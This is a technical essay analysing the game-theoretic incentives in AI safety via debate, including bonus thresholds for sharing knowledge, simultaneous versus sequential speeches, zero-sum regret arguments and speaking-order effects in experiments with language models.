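The first mover acts on its belief about p, which may be wrong. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the game ends after the second player's reply. The study asked the model what it would do in each position and what it expected of its partner. As second mover it reciprocated 98 per cent of the time, but it estimated the chance that its partner would reciprocate at only 67 per cent. In the running example, the threshold is 3.8 using the true rate and 1.4 using the estimate. With a bonus of 2 or 3, a first mover relying on the estimate would therefore argue hard against a partner almost certain to reciprocate.

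However, GPT-4o did not always choose the move its own estimates favored. In one version of the game, each player got 45 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. Based on GPT-4o's estimates, the first mover would have averaged about 32 points by cooperating and 39 by defecting, yet GPT-4o cooperated 94 per cent of the time. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated in the same game, and their estimates of others' cooperation tended to be low. Their behavior was much closer to what backward induction assumes.

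### Debaters that make mistakes

Backward induction also assumes that a player always takes the better option, even if it is better by only a hundredth of a point. Economists often replace this assumption with a *logit choice rule*, under which a player usually takes the better option but sometimes errs, and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give the probability that a player chooses the first of two options as

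1 / (1 + e^(−βx)),

where x is the amount by which the first option's expected payoff exceeds the second's. (They write λ for the precision β, which has nothing to do with Young's bonus.) If the options are equally good, the player picks each half the time. With β = 1, it picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 point and 98 per cent of the time when it is 4 points. As β increases, errors become rarer and the rule approaches the perfect choices of the standard theory.

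*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended the rule to sequential games. The calculation still starts from the last move, but each player now allows for the chance that those who move later may err. For example, suppose the bonus is 5 and β is 1. If the first mover shares, the second mover gets 10 by sharing and 7 by arguing hard, so it shares with probability 0.953. Sharing is then worth 0.953 × 10 + 0.047 × 2, or about 9.6, to the first mover. Arguing hard is worth almost exactly 11, because the second mover hardly ever answers it by sharing. Because of this 1.4-point difference, the first mover shares with probability 0.20, and the judge's expected score is 6.7 rather than 6.

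The same calculation for other bonuses gives these expected scores:

| Bonus λ | No errors | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 10 or 6 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Errors turn the step into a curve. They lower the score when the bonus is small. When the bonus is just above the threshold, they raise the score slightly, because the first mover sometimes shares by mistake and the second usually follows. Errors also reduce the bonus at which the first mover is equally likely to share or argue hard, from 4 for perfect players to about 3.9 when β is 1 and about 3.0 when β is 0.3. Sharing is less attractive to a first mover that expects errors because it is less sure the second will share in return.

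In other games, the possibility of errors encourages cooperation. Goeree and colleagues discuss the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two sums of money or pass. Each pass doubles both sums and switches which player stands to get the larger one. By backward induction, the first player should take the money immediately. In an experiment with four turns, only 7 per cent did. Passing makes sense if the other player is likely enough to pass too, and McKelvey and Palfrey found that a model with errors could explain behavior that had looked like altruism. Real debaters therefore may not stop sharing at exactly the bonus Young calculates, and their mistakes may not always make matters worse.

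It is doubtful whether language models follow the logit rule either. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) analysed 1,855 games played by seven models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In a bluffing game, a model's general tendency to bluff predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium they tested, including those that allow for errors. That tendency ranged from 11 to 73 per cent and, for some models, depended on the wording of the prompt. A different framing raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 per cent to at least 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent. If debaters have similarly fixed habits, telling them about a larger or smaller bonus might change little.

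The bonus would more likely influence debaters through training, which reinforces whatever has earned more reward. Young assumes that debaters reach equilibrium but acknowledges that training might not get them there. The example shows one way it could fail. Suppose the bonus is 3, so that the equilibrium is to share, but an untrained second mover chooses at random. A first mover that shares gets 10 or 2, an average of 6. One that argues hard gets 5 or 9, an average of 7. Early training therefore favors arguing hard. If the first mover stops sharing before the second has learned to reciprocate, the second never gets the chance to learn, and the pair may stay at a score of 6. Their strategies would then form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because the second mover would do better to share if the first did. A designer could use the threshold λ* to check that sharing is stable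 once established, but not to determine whether training will establish it.

### Where R, P and S come from

The proof gives each model a single direction of knowledge, at right angles to the other's, and then assigns the three scores, R, P and S, to the pairs of actions rather than deriving them from Young's geometry. It does not specify which answer the judge sees when one debater shares and the other argues hard, or why that answer should be worse than the result of two hard arguments.

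That last assumption produces the case in which the second mover would have reciprocated. This happens for bonuses between R − P and R − S, a range of width P − S, or 4 points in the example. In the simplest geometric case, each model scores 0.707 alone and the two together score 1. If one model shares its half and the other insists on its own answer, the judge could presumably still choose an answer worth 0.707. S would then equal P, and the same bonus would make both debaters unwilling to share. For S to be lower than P, a mismatch has to lower the score. That might happen if the debater that shares uses up its turn on a fragment and never presents a complete answer, but this would have to be shown for a particular debate format.

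Young also equates the gap R − P with the debate advantage Δ, but the two are equal only if mutual hard argument scores exactly as much as the better model would alone. Suppose that model would score 7 alone, but a heated exchange leaves the judge with a 6. Then Δ is 3 while the threshold and the loss are both 4, and a designer who sets the bonus too high would have done better not to hold a debate. If the better model would score only 5 alone, and the exchange still yields a 6 because each side has to defend its answer, Δ is 5 and the threshold is still 4. To know how large a bonus is safe, a designer would need to measure the score that two forceful debaters produce together, not just the score each model gets alone.

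One of Young's examples of compositional knowledge does not satisfy the proposition's assumptions. There, each model scores zero alone and the two together score 0.707. If P is the score of the better model alone, P is zero, so S cannot be both lower than P and at least zero, as Young requires. If we set S to zero as well, the threshold is 0.707, the entire value of the joint answer. Debaters whose knowledge is useless until combined would therefore be the hardest to keep from sharing, provided each is certain the other will reciprocate.

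Ranking R above P assumes a view of what debate is for. In Young's game, arguing hard improves the score only in reply to hard argument, where it raises the score from 2 to 6. Two debaters who share always do better than two who argue hard. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to criticize each other, and if joint answers often contained errors that only a determined opponent would look for, that criticism might bring P close to R or even above it. With P at 9, a bonus of just over 1 would end sharing, but the designer would lose only 1 point. With P at 11, the debaters would argue hard without any bonus, and the designer would want them to. A low threshold is therefore not always a bad sign, since it may mean that forceful argument does nearly as well as sharing.

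Proposition 17 is only the claim that a large enough bonus prevents sharing in some debates, and one game with two actions per player is enough to prove it. Real debaters have more than two options. A debater that could withhold only the least useful part of what it knows would barely lower the score, and if withholding that part earned it some of the bonus, it might start to do so at a bonus well below 4.

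## Whether the debaters or the designer lose

Young calls the loss of the joint answer a coordination failure. In the strict sense, a coordination failure leaves players stuck in one equilibrium when they would all prefer another. Two hunters who chase hares because neither trusts the other are in this position, since each would get more from the stag. Young's game doesn't fit this definition, because debaters who argue hard prefer the result to mutual sharing and only the designer is worse off.

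### What the debaters prefer

The game has four possible outcomes, shown here with the first mover's payoff before the second mover's:

| | Second mover shares | Second mover argues hard |
|---|---|---|
| First mover shares | R, R | S, S + λ |
| First mover argues hard | S + λ, S | P + λ, P + λ |

If both debaters argue hard, each gets P + λ. This is more than R exactly when λ is above R − P, the threshold λ* where sharing collapses. Because P is above S, it is also more than S or S + λ at any bonus. Above the threshold, mutual hard argument is therefore the best of the four outcomes for both debaters. With a bonus of 5, even a second mover that was willing to share ends up a point better off because the first mover argued hard.

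The debaters' preferences and their behavior change at the same bonus because, as long as the second mover copies the first, the first mover chooses for both of them between mutual sharing and mutual hard argument. Each outcome gives the two debaters equal payoffs, so the first mover makes the choice the second would have made.

The reward is badly set. The designer wants a good answer but gives each debater 5 points for arguing hard, which lowers the score by 4 when both do it. Lowering the bonus below 4 would help, but letting the debaters talk beforehand would not, because they would agree to argue hard.

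Hard argument might benefit the designer in a way that the judge's score leaves out, perhaps by showing which debater to trust on later questions. If that benefit were worth more than 4 points, the designer would not lose either, but the model includes no such benefit.

The collapse is not a prisoner's dilemma, though it is easy to mistake for one. In the usual terms, the reward here is R, the punishment is P + λ, the temptation is S + λ and the sucker's payoff is S, where λ is the bonus. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation exceeds the reward, which here requires a bonus above R − S, or 8. The reward also exceeds the punishment, which requires a bonus below R − P, or 4, so no bonus can meet both conditions.

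| Bonus λ | Payoffs from best to worst | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | reward, punishment, temptation, sucker's payoff | 10, 9, 5, 2 |
| 5 | punishment, reward, temptation, sucker's payoff | 11, 10, 7, 2 |
| 9 | punishment, temptation, reward, sucker's payoff | 15, 11, 10, 2 |

The punishment exceeds the temptation in every row. A debater that argues hard does better when its opponent also argues hard, because the answer then scores 6 instead of 2. Young's game is therefore never a cooperative dilemma as Peña and colleagues define it. With a bonus of 3, it is a stag hunt under the looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With a bonus of 9, it is what game theorists call *deadlock*, in which arguing hard is the better action whatever the opponent does and both players are satisfied with the outcome.

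### If both debaters speak at once

Suppose that the debaters write their speeches at the same time. The payoffs are the same, but there can now be two equilibria.

Both debaters arguing hard is always an equilibrium, because a debater that switched to sharing on its own would get S instead of P + λ. Both sharing is also an equilibrium when the bonus is below R − S, because a debater that switched to arguing hard would then get less than R. With any bonus below 8, the debaters may therefore end up in either outcome, depending on what each expects the other to do.

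This version allows a coordination failure in the strict sense. With a bonus of 3, each debater gets 10 if both share and 9 if both argue hard. If each expects the other to argue hard, both do, and neither gains by switching, because a debater who shares alone gets 2. Each debater then loses 1 point, and the designer loses 4 points of quality.

How confident must a debater be in its opponent before it shares? Let q be the probability that the opponent shares. In the running example, sharing is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. Arguing hard is worth (2 + λ)q + (6 + λ)(1 − q), or 6 + λ − 4q. Sharing is therefore better if q is above (4 + λ)/12. In general, the critical probability is

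(λ + P − S) / (R + P − 2S).

A debater with no bonus shares if it thinks its opponent at least 33 per cent likely to do so. With a bonus of 3 it needs 58 per cent, with a bonus of 5 it needs 75 per cent, and with a bonus of 8 it needs certainty. (If each debater shares with exactly the critical probability, neither can gain by changing, so this is a third equilibrium. It is unstable, since any small shift in expectations moves both debaters away from it.)

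John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* as a way of comparing equilibria when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to take either action. Against such an opponent, sharing is worth (R + S)/2 and arguing hard is worth (S + P)/2 + λ. The mismatch score S cancels out, because the debater faces an even chance of a mismatch whichever action it takes. Sharing is risk-dominant if

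λ < (R − P)/2,

which is 2 in the example, half the threshold for debaters who take turns.

With a bonus between 2 and 4, both debaters prefer mutual sharing, but arguing hard is the safer, or risk-dominant, choice, which is why early training favored it in the earlier example with a bonus of 3. Risk dominance does not determine what a particular pair will do. At a bonus of 3, two debaters that already share would have good reason to continue, since each needs to be only 58 per cent confident that the other will share.

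| Bonus λ | Equilibria when both speak at once | Outcome both debaters prefer | Safer action | Equilibrium when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | both share, or both argue hard | both share | share | both share |
| 2 to 4 | both share, or both argue hard | both share | argue hard | both share |
| 4 to 8 | both share, or both argue hard | both argue hard | argue hard | both argue hard |
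| Above 8 | both argue hard | both argue hard | argue hard | both argue hard |

### What taking turns changes

When the bonus is below the threshold of 4, taking turns protects the joint answer, as it does in the stag hunt, because neither debater has to guess what the other will do. This protection is most valuable when the bonus is between 2 and 4, because debaters who spoke simultaneously might well choose the safer action and lose the joint answer.

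With a bonus between 4 and 8, taking turns can harm the designer. Suppose the bonus is 5 and two debaters who speak at the same time are both sharing. A debater that switched to arguing hard would get 7 instead of 10, so neither switches. If they took turns, the first mover could switch and rely on the second to follow, and both would get 11. The designer would lose 4 points by having them speak in turn.

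This harm occurs only if the debaters would otherwise have shared, and at a bonus of 5 they have little reason to start. Both prefer the outcome where they both argue hard, and arguing hard is also the safer choice. Sharing is more likely to be left over from an earlier stage of training. If a designer established sharing with a bonus of 1 and then raised the bonus to 5, debaters who spoke at the same time could keep sharing because neither would gain by switching alone.

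The same inertia works against the designer once debaters have settled into hard argument. Cutting the bonus from 5 back to 1 might not restore sharing between debaters who speak simultaneously, because the first to try sharing would get 2 instead of 7. When debaters speak in turn, the first mover could restore sharing alone if the opponent still answered sharing with sharing, because the first mover would then get 10.

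Young writes that the sequential structure of debate "becomes a liability in the compositional setting" because it gives the first mover an incentive to deviate. In the example, it is a liability only for bonuses between 4 and 8, and only compared with debaters who would have shared if they had spoken at the same time. Below 4 it is an advantage, and above 8 it makes no difference. The first mover's partner also gains as much as the first mover does, although the word "deviate" suggests that the first mover lets its partner down.

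### A prize taken from the other debater

Young motivates the bonus by saying that each debater has an incentive to win. But if both argue hard, both collect the bonus, even though they cannot both win. A prize for winning would work more like a transfer between the debaters. Suppose a debater that argues hard takes λ points from an opponent that shares. If both argue hard and are evenly matched, each is as likely to win the prize as to lose it, so each gets P on average.

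| | Second mover shares | Second mover argues hard |
|---|---|---|
| First mover shares | R, R | S − λ, S + λ |
| First mover argues hard | S + λ, S − λ | P, P |

The second mover still shares in response to sharing if the bonus is below R − S, and it still argues hard if the first mover does. But the first mover's payoff from arguing hard is now only P. Since R is above P, the first mover shares whenever it expects the second to share in return. The threshold rises from R − P to R − S, or from 4 to 8 in the example.

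A transfer moves points between the debaters without adding any, so their payoffs add up to twice the judge's score. Any outcome that lowers the score leaves at least one debater worse off. Young's bonus adds λ to the total for every debater that argues hard, so both can gain from a worse answer.

When the transfer is above 8, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. With a transfer of 9, the temptation is 11, the reward 10, the punishment 6 and the sucker's payoff −7. If the first mover shared, the second would get 11 by arguing hard and 10 by sharing, so it would argue hard and leave the first with −7. The first mover foresees this and argues hard too. Both get 6, although each would get 10 if both shared.

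| | Bonus of 5 | Transfer of 5 | Bonus of 9 | Transfer of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover's reply to sharing | shares | shares | argues hard | argues hard |
| First mover's payoff from sharing | 10 | 10 | 2 | −7 |
| First mover's payoff from arguing hard | 11 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Equilibrium | both argue hard | both share | both argue hard | both argue hard |
| Each debater's payoff | 11 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
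| Judge's score | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The two versions produce the same speeches and the same score at 9, but they call for different remedies. In the game with a transfer, the debaters and the designer would each gain 4 points if the second mover could commit to sharing whenever the first mover shares. This commitment would be useless in Young's version because neither debater wants to share. Repeated play is also more useful to debaters who regret the outcome than to those who like it.

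Strictly speaking, even the prisoner's dilemma is a failure of cooperation, not coordination, because mutual sharing is not an equilibrium. A coordination failure can occur if the debaters speak simultaneously and the transfer is below 8. There are then two equilibria, one where both debaters share and one where both argue hard, and they prefer the first. As before, arguing hard becomes the safer choice when the transfer reaches 2. Taking turns removes the risk of coordination failure. With a transfer, it also never makes the outcome worse, because above 8 there is only one equilibrium whether debaters take turns or speak simultaneously.

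These results depend on the debaters being evenly matched. If the first mover expects to win the prize 90 per cent of the time when both argue hard, its payoff from arguing hard is 6 + 0.8λ, and it stops sharing when the transfer exceeds 5. If it is certain to win, the threshold is 4, as in Young's game. If it expects to win no more than 75 per cent of the time, it still shares up to a transfer of 8. A strong first mover can therefore gain from arguing hard while its partner loses. With a transfer of 6 and a 90 per cent chance of winning, the first mover expects 10.8 and the second expects 1.2, whereas sharing would have given each 10.

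### Lasting regret in zero-sum debates

Training might never settle if a game has more than one equilibrium, or only equilibria in which players randomize. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Debate to Equilibrium* that debate has this kind of problem. In their alternative, ECON, a coordinating model sends the other models a short strategy and combines their answers. The other models don't read one another's answers, and each learns to choose its response based on its beliefs about what the rest will do.

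The argument concerns *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent would get at equilibrium and the reward it actually gets, added up over training. For ECON, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret that grows with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps brings at most about ten times the regret, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. For debate, they conclude that regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the average never disappears.

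The result for debate assumes that the debaters' rewards always add up to the same total and that the game has no *pure* equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomizes. Xie and colleagues list the second assumption as a condition of their lemma but do not show that debates satisfy it. Some zero-sum games do satisfy it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can beat any throw it can predict.

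Young's two actions do not produce a game like this. Suppose each debater cares only about its lead over the other. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, note that comparing payoffs this way turns any symmetric two-player game into a symmetric zero-sum game, and that every symmetric zero-sum game can be produced this way. Both debaters receive the same judge's score, so it cancels out of the comparison. A debater that argues hard against one that shares finishes λ ahead, and otherwise they finish level. With any bonus above zero, arguing hard is therefore better whatever the opponent does, and it is a pure equilibrium for both to argue hard. Because the debaters no longer care about the quality of the answer, the threshold for sharing falls from 4 to 0.

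Whether other zero-sum debates have a pure equilibrium depends on their rules:

- **Two actions and identical roles.** *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) cites a theorem by Cheng and colleagues that a game of this kind always has a pure equilibrium.
- **More actions and identical roles.** Duersch and colleagues prove that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium unless it is a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to some other. A debate could work this way if a bold claim beat a cautious one, a fact-check beat a bold claim, and a cautious claim beat a fact-check by leaving nothing to correct.
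- **Different roles.** Suppose that a proposer has time to defend one of two weak points while a critic prepares an attack on one of them, and the critic wins if it picks the undefended point. This is the game of matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

If debaters take turns and see every earlier move, and the debate must end, backward induction always finds a pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors played in turn, for example, the second player picks whatever beats the first player's choice. The condition Xie and colleagues assume could therefore hold if debaters prepare their cases simultaneously or have private knowledge that makes bluffing worthwhile, but it does not hold in every zero-sum debate.

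The conclusion about regret has a more basic problem. If rewards always add up to the same total, the debaters' actual rewards and their equilibrium rewards have the same sum. Their total regret, as Xie and colleagues define it, is therefore zero however they play, so it cannot grow with the number of steps. The lemma Xie and colleagues use applies a harsher standard, comparing each action with the best reply to what the opponents did. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random falls short of that standard in most rounds, even though random play is the equilibrium strategy.

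ECON did better than debate in experiments. On the test set of a travel-planning benchmark, it produced acceptable plans for 9.3 per cent of requests using GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 3.7 per cent for three rounds of debate. However, in the form of debate that Xie and colleagues describe, models refine one another's proposals until they reach a consensus. They do not compete for a fixed prize, so the experiment does not test the zero-sum argument.

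### Choosing between equilibria

In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) revise the approach behind ECON. They accept that an equilibrium exists but point out that, if there are several, this does not determine which one the agents will learn. Suppose one equilibrium gives the agents a higher total payoff than another, and training keeps reaching the worse one with at least some fixed probability. Regret then grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the agents are in equilibrium at every step.

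In the simultaneous version of Young's game with a bonus of 3, the debaters' payoffs add up to 20 if both share and 18 if both argue hard. If they both argue hard in 300 of 1,000 training steps and share in the rest, their regret by this measure is 600 points, while the judge's score falls short by 1,200. With a bonus of 5, the payoffs add up to 20 if both share and 22 if both argue hard. Sharing then counts as the mistake, so a training method that eliminated the debaters' regret would also eliminate the joint answer. Regret calculated from debaters' rewards is a good guide to the designer's losses only when the bonus is below λ*.

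*DICE* also contains a lemma on debate, with an example in which one agent proposes a solution and the other criticizes it. The critic can prepare an attack if the proposer is predictable, so the proposer varies its proposals, and the critic varies its criticism in response. Both keep randomizing when they could have agreed on a better joint plan. As with ECON, the lemma assumes that the randomness persists, and the lasting loss follows from that assumption.

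Xie and colleagues looked for this pattern by having two language models play a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. The models stayed fixed while a small added network learned to choose their actions. When the models debated for three rounds at each step, their choices remained highly random throughout training, and their welfare levelled off about 0.14 below the reference on the study's scale. Their Hanabi score was 15.8, compared with 14.3 for agents that simply learned best responses and 18.7 for agents trained with the new method. The experiment suggests that exchanging arguments may not be enough for agents to settle on a good joint strategy. It cannot show that competition was the cause, because Hanabi players share a single score and have no opponent to guard against.

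The method in *DICE* rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choices. At equilibrium, they follow the logit choice rule, with a *temperature* equal to 1/β in the earlier notation. A high enough temperature leaves only one equilibrium. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose left, 0.7 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. Several equilibria exist at low temperatures, but above about 0.26 there is only one, in which the players usually choose left. Raising the temperature further makes their choices more random and lowers their payoffs.

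In that game, the option both players prefer is also the safer one. In Young's game with simultaneous speeches, the preferred option can be the riskier one, and a high temperature then favors the safer one. At a temperature of 2, only one equilibrium remains, whether the bonus is 1 or 3. With a bonus of 1, each debater shares 96 per cent of the time and the judge's expected score is 9.4. With a bonus of 3, each shares only 4 per cent of the time and the expected score falls to 5.7, although both debaters would still prefer mutual sharing. The method makes the outcome predictable, but the designer would have to keep the bonus below 2, or let the second debater hear the first, to make it a good one.

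## Speaking first: incentive, advantage and disadvantage

With a bonus of 5, the first mover in Young's game abandons sharing and the second mover does the same. Both debaters get 11 points, so neither gains from its place in the order. Young claims only that the order gives the first mover an incentive to deviate. A debater has that incentive if it would argue hard when speaking first but would keep sharing if both spoke at once. A *first-mover advantage* would instead mean that a debater scores more by speaking first than by speaking second, and a *last-mover advantage* that it scores more by speaking last, because its opponent cannot answer.

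Young's debaters earn the same as each other at every bonus level, so a debater would have no reason to prefer speaking first or second. Comparing what first and second speakers earn would therefore not reveal that sharing had collapsed.

### When speaking first pays

The payoffs stay equal because Young assumes that P is greater than S, so the second mover responds to hard argument with hard argument. Suppose instead that one honest contribution helps the judge a great deal. The answer scores 8 if only one debater shares and 2 if both argue hard, while R is still 10 and the bonus is still 4.

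If the first mover shares, the second gets 10 by sharing and 12 by arguing hard, so it argues hard and leaves the first with 8. If the first mover argues hard, the second gets 8 by sharing and 6 by arguing hard, so it shares and the first gets 12. The first mover therefore argues hard and earns 12 to the second's 8, a first-mover advantage of 4 points.

The payoffs match those of the snowdrift game, in which the driver who chooses first stays in the car. If the second mover threatened to meet hard argument with hard argument, the threat would not be credible, because the second mover would score 2 points less by carrying it out.

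| Bonus λ | Reply to sharing | Reply to hard argument | First mover gets | Second mover gets | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares (10 against 9) | shares (8 against 3) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | argues hard (12 against 10) | shares (8 against 6) | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | argues hard (15 against 10) | argues hard (9 against 8) | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The score now falls in two steps, from 10 to 8 when the bonus passes 2 and from 8 to 2 when it passes 6. At a bonus of 7, both debaters get 9 but would each get 10 if they both shared. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, which could not arise under Young's bonus while P was above S.

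In general, the first mover has an advantage if the bonus is above R − S and below S − P. Such a bonus exists only if S is more than halfway from P to R, meaning that losing one debater's contribution lowers the score less than then losing the other's as well. When S is above P, full sharing ends at a bonus of R − S instead of R − P. Whichever score is higher, the threshold is R minus the larger of S and P.

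### Why the last word can be worth more

In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a debater has reason to speak later, because it can then choose its reply. Kovařík and Carey study this in a simplified game called *feature debate*. The world is described by a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question under debate is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on these features. Both debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is.

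The debaters first state their answers simultaneously. A random draw then decides who argues first, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. Lying does not help them, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalize the liar. The judge updates its belief after each revelation by the rules of probability, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. At the end, each debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

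The debater with the higher answer therefore wants to push the judge's belief up, and the other wants to push it down. Suppose each speaks once. Let φ(x, y) be the judge's final belief if the first of these debaters reveals x and the second reveals y. If the debater pushing up speaks first, it has to pick the x that holds up best against the most damaging reply. If it speaks second, it can fit x to whatever y its opponent chose. The result can only be higher:

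max over x of min over y of φ(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of φ(x, y).

The same holds for longer debates. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval from the left-hand value, L, to the right-hand value, H. A debater who answers outside the interval loses, on average, half the answer's distance from it, while all answers inside do equally well, because each debater is as likely to speak last as first.

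A small version of one of their examples shows how wide the interval can be. A box has three switches, each on with probability 1 in 100. The question is whether an odd number are on. All three are on, so the right answer is 1. Each debater may reveal one switch or some irrelevant fact.

| Switches revealed to be on | Judge's belief that the number is odd |
|---|---|
| none | 0.029 |
| one | 0.980 |
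| two | 0.010 |

If the debater pushing up speaks last, it can always end the debate with the judge's belief at 0.980, by revealing a switch if its opponent has not and something irrelevant if its opponent has. If the debater pushing down speaks last, it can answer a revealed switch with a second one, which takes the belief to 0.010. Its opponent therefore does better to reveal nothing relevant, which leaves the belief at 0.029. So L is 0.029 and H is 0.980. With more switches and more turns, each revelation moves the judge from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other, and whoever speaks last determines the final belief.

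When both debaters answer optimally, the one who argues second gains the distance between their answers, and the first loses the same amount. If one answers 0.980 and the other 0.029, that distance is 0.951. If they give the same answer, neither gains an advantage from the order. Kovařík and Carey note in a footnote that if the debaters know the order before they answer, the second debater chooses L or H with equal probability. Its expected gain is then half the width of the interval, or about 0.475 here.

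A wide interval means that optimal debaters can give an answer far from the truth. Every answer in the interval is optimal for them, and at least one end must be half the interval's width or more from the truth. The largest error under optimal play is therefore at least (H − L)/2, with equality only if the truth is exactly in the middle. In the example this minimum is 0.475, but the truth is 1 and answering 0.029 is optimal, so the error can reach 0.971. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar check, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether it still swings at the end.

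Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Two debaters who happen to give similar answers will show little order effect even if the interval is wide. A debate can also reach the same wrong conclusion in either order. Suppose the box has six switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether all six are on. They are, but the honest debater would need six revelations to prove it, while its opponent needs none, and each may make only one. The honest debater reveals one switch, its opponent reveals something irrelevant, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1/32 whoever spoke last. The interval has zero width, but the error is 0.97.

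Speaking order also does not matter when the features are independent pieces of evidence on a yes-or-no question. Each feature then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever came before, so each debater presents its strongest evidence and the total is the same in either order. Speaking last is an advantage when the meaning of one argument depends on another, as it does with the three switches.

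### Making the order fair

Irving and colleagues expected that speaking first might be a significant advantage or disadvantage in practice, and proposed three remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, though the game might then be noisier or harder to learn. They could hold two debates and swap roles, though the judge would have twice as much to read. Or the disadvantaged side could receive compensation points, like the 6.5 points that the second player gets in Go. For this last remedy, the judge would have to give graded scores instead of just naming a winner, and they were unsure how to ask for such scores.

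Fixed compensation does not change Young's threshold. Suppose the second mover gets c extra points whatever either debater does. If the first mover has shared, the second compares R + c with S + λ + c, and c cancels, as it does if the first mover has argued hard. The first mover's payoffs have not changed, so it still compares R with P + λ, and the threshold is still R − P, or 4 in the running example. Compensation would also introduce an unfairness, because Young's debaters earn the same without it.

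Compensation makes the game fair when the first speaker has an advantage. When S is 8, P is 2 and the bonus is 4, moving 2 points from the first mover to the second changes their payoffs from 12 and 8 to 10 each. The first mover still argues hard, and the judge still gets an answer worth 8.

Swapping roles has the same result if each debater's reward is the sum of its payoffs from the two debates. The second debate has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium (unless the bonus is exactly at a threshold), so the first debate can't affect how it is played, and the debaters treat the two separately. In the running example with a bonus of 5, they argue hard in both debates and each gets 22. In the game where speaking first is an advantage, each debater gets 12 once and 8 once, for the same total of 20 as if both had shared throughout, but the judge gets two answers worth 8 instead of two worth 10.

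These two remedies equalize the positions, but λ* depends on how a debater in a given position compares its two actions. A payment can move the threshold only if it depends on what the debater does, as it would if the designer gave the two speakers different bonuses. Having the debaters speak simultaneously changes the game, but with a bonus below 8, mutual sharing and mutual hard argument are both equilibria.

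### Order effects in debates between language models

Depending on the theory of how people listen, either the first or the second speaker could have the advantage. *The First and Last Word in Debates*, a game-theoretic study of two advocates before a listener, notes that presenting first might set the agenda, while presenting second is valuable if the listener remembers only the last word. Kovařík and Carey also allow that anchoring and framing could favor the first speaker in some real debates.

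*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of sequential and simultaneous debate. Carro and colleagues chose 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and had o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate them in every pairing. Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the simultaneous debates, the judge saw the arguments in both orders. In the sequential debates, swapping the arguments afterwards made no sense because the second debater could read and answer the first one's latest argument. Carro and colleagues instead ran each question twice, with each debater opening once.

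That gave 290 sequential debates per pairing. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and chance would rarely move that number outside 128 to 162. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half of the debates. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 per cent of the debates.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to order. Before each sequential debate, the first debater read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then chose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they thought this judge would like, which meant arguing against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they did so, and the real judge was given no such views and was told to be objective. For a given question, the judge chose the same side in an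 average of 85.9 per cent of the sequential debates, which suggests that the choice of side mattered a great deal. The second debater may have won partly because the first had left it the easier side to defend.

Human judges, by contrast, seem to have favoured the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates written by a language model about who was guilty in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. The participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. They therefore sided with the first speaker about six times in ten, whether or not it was right.

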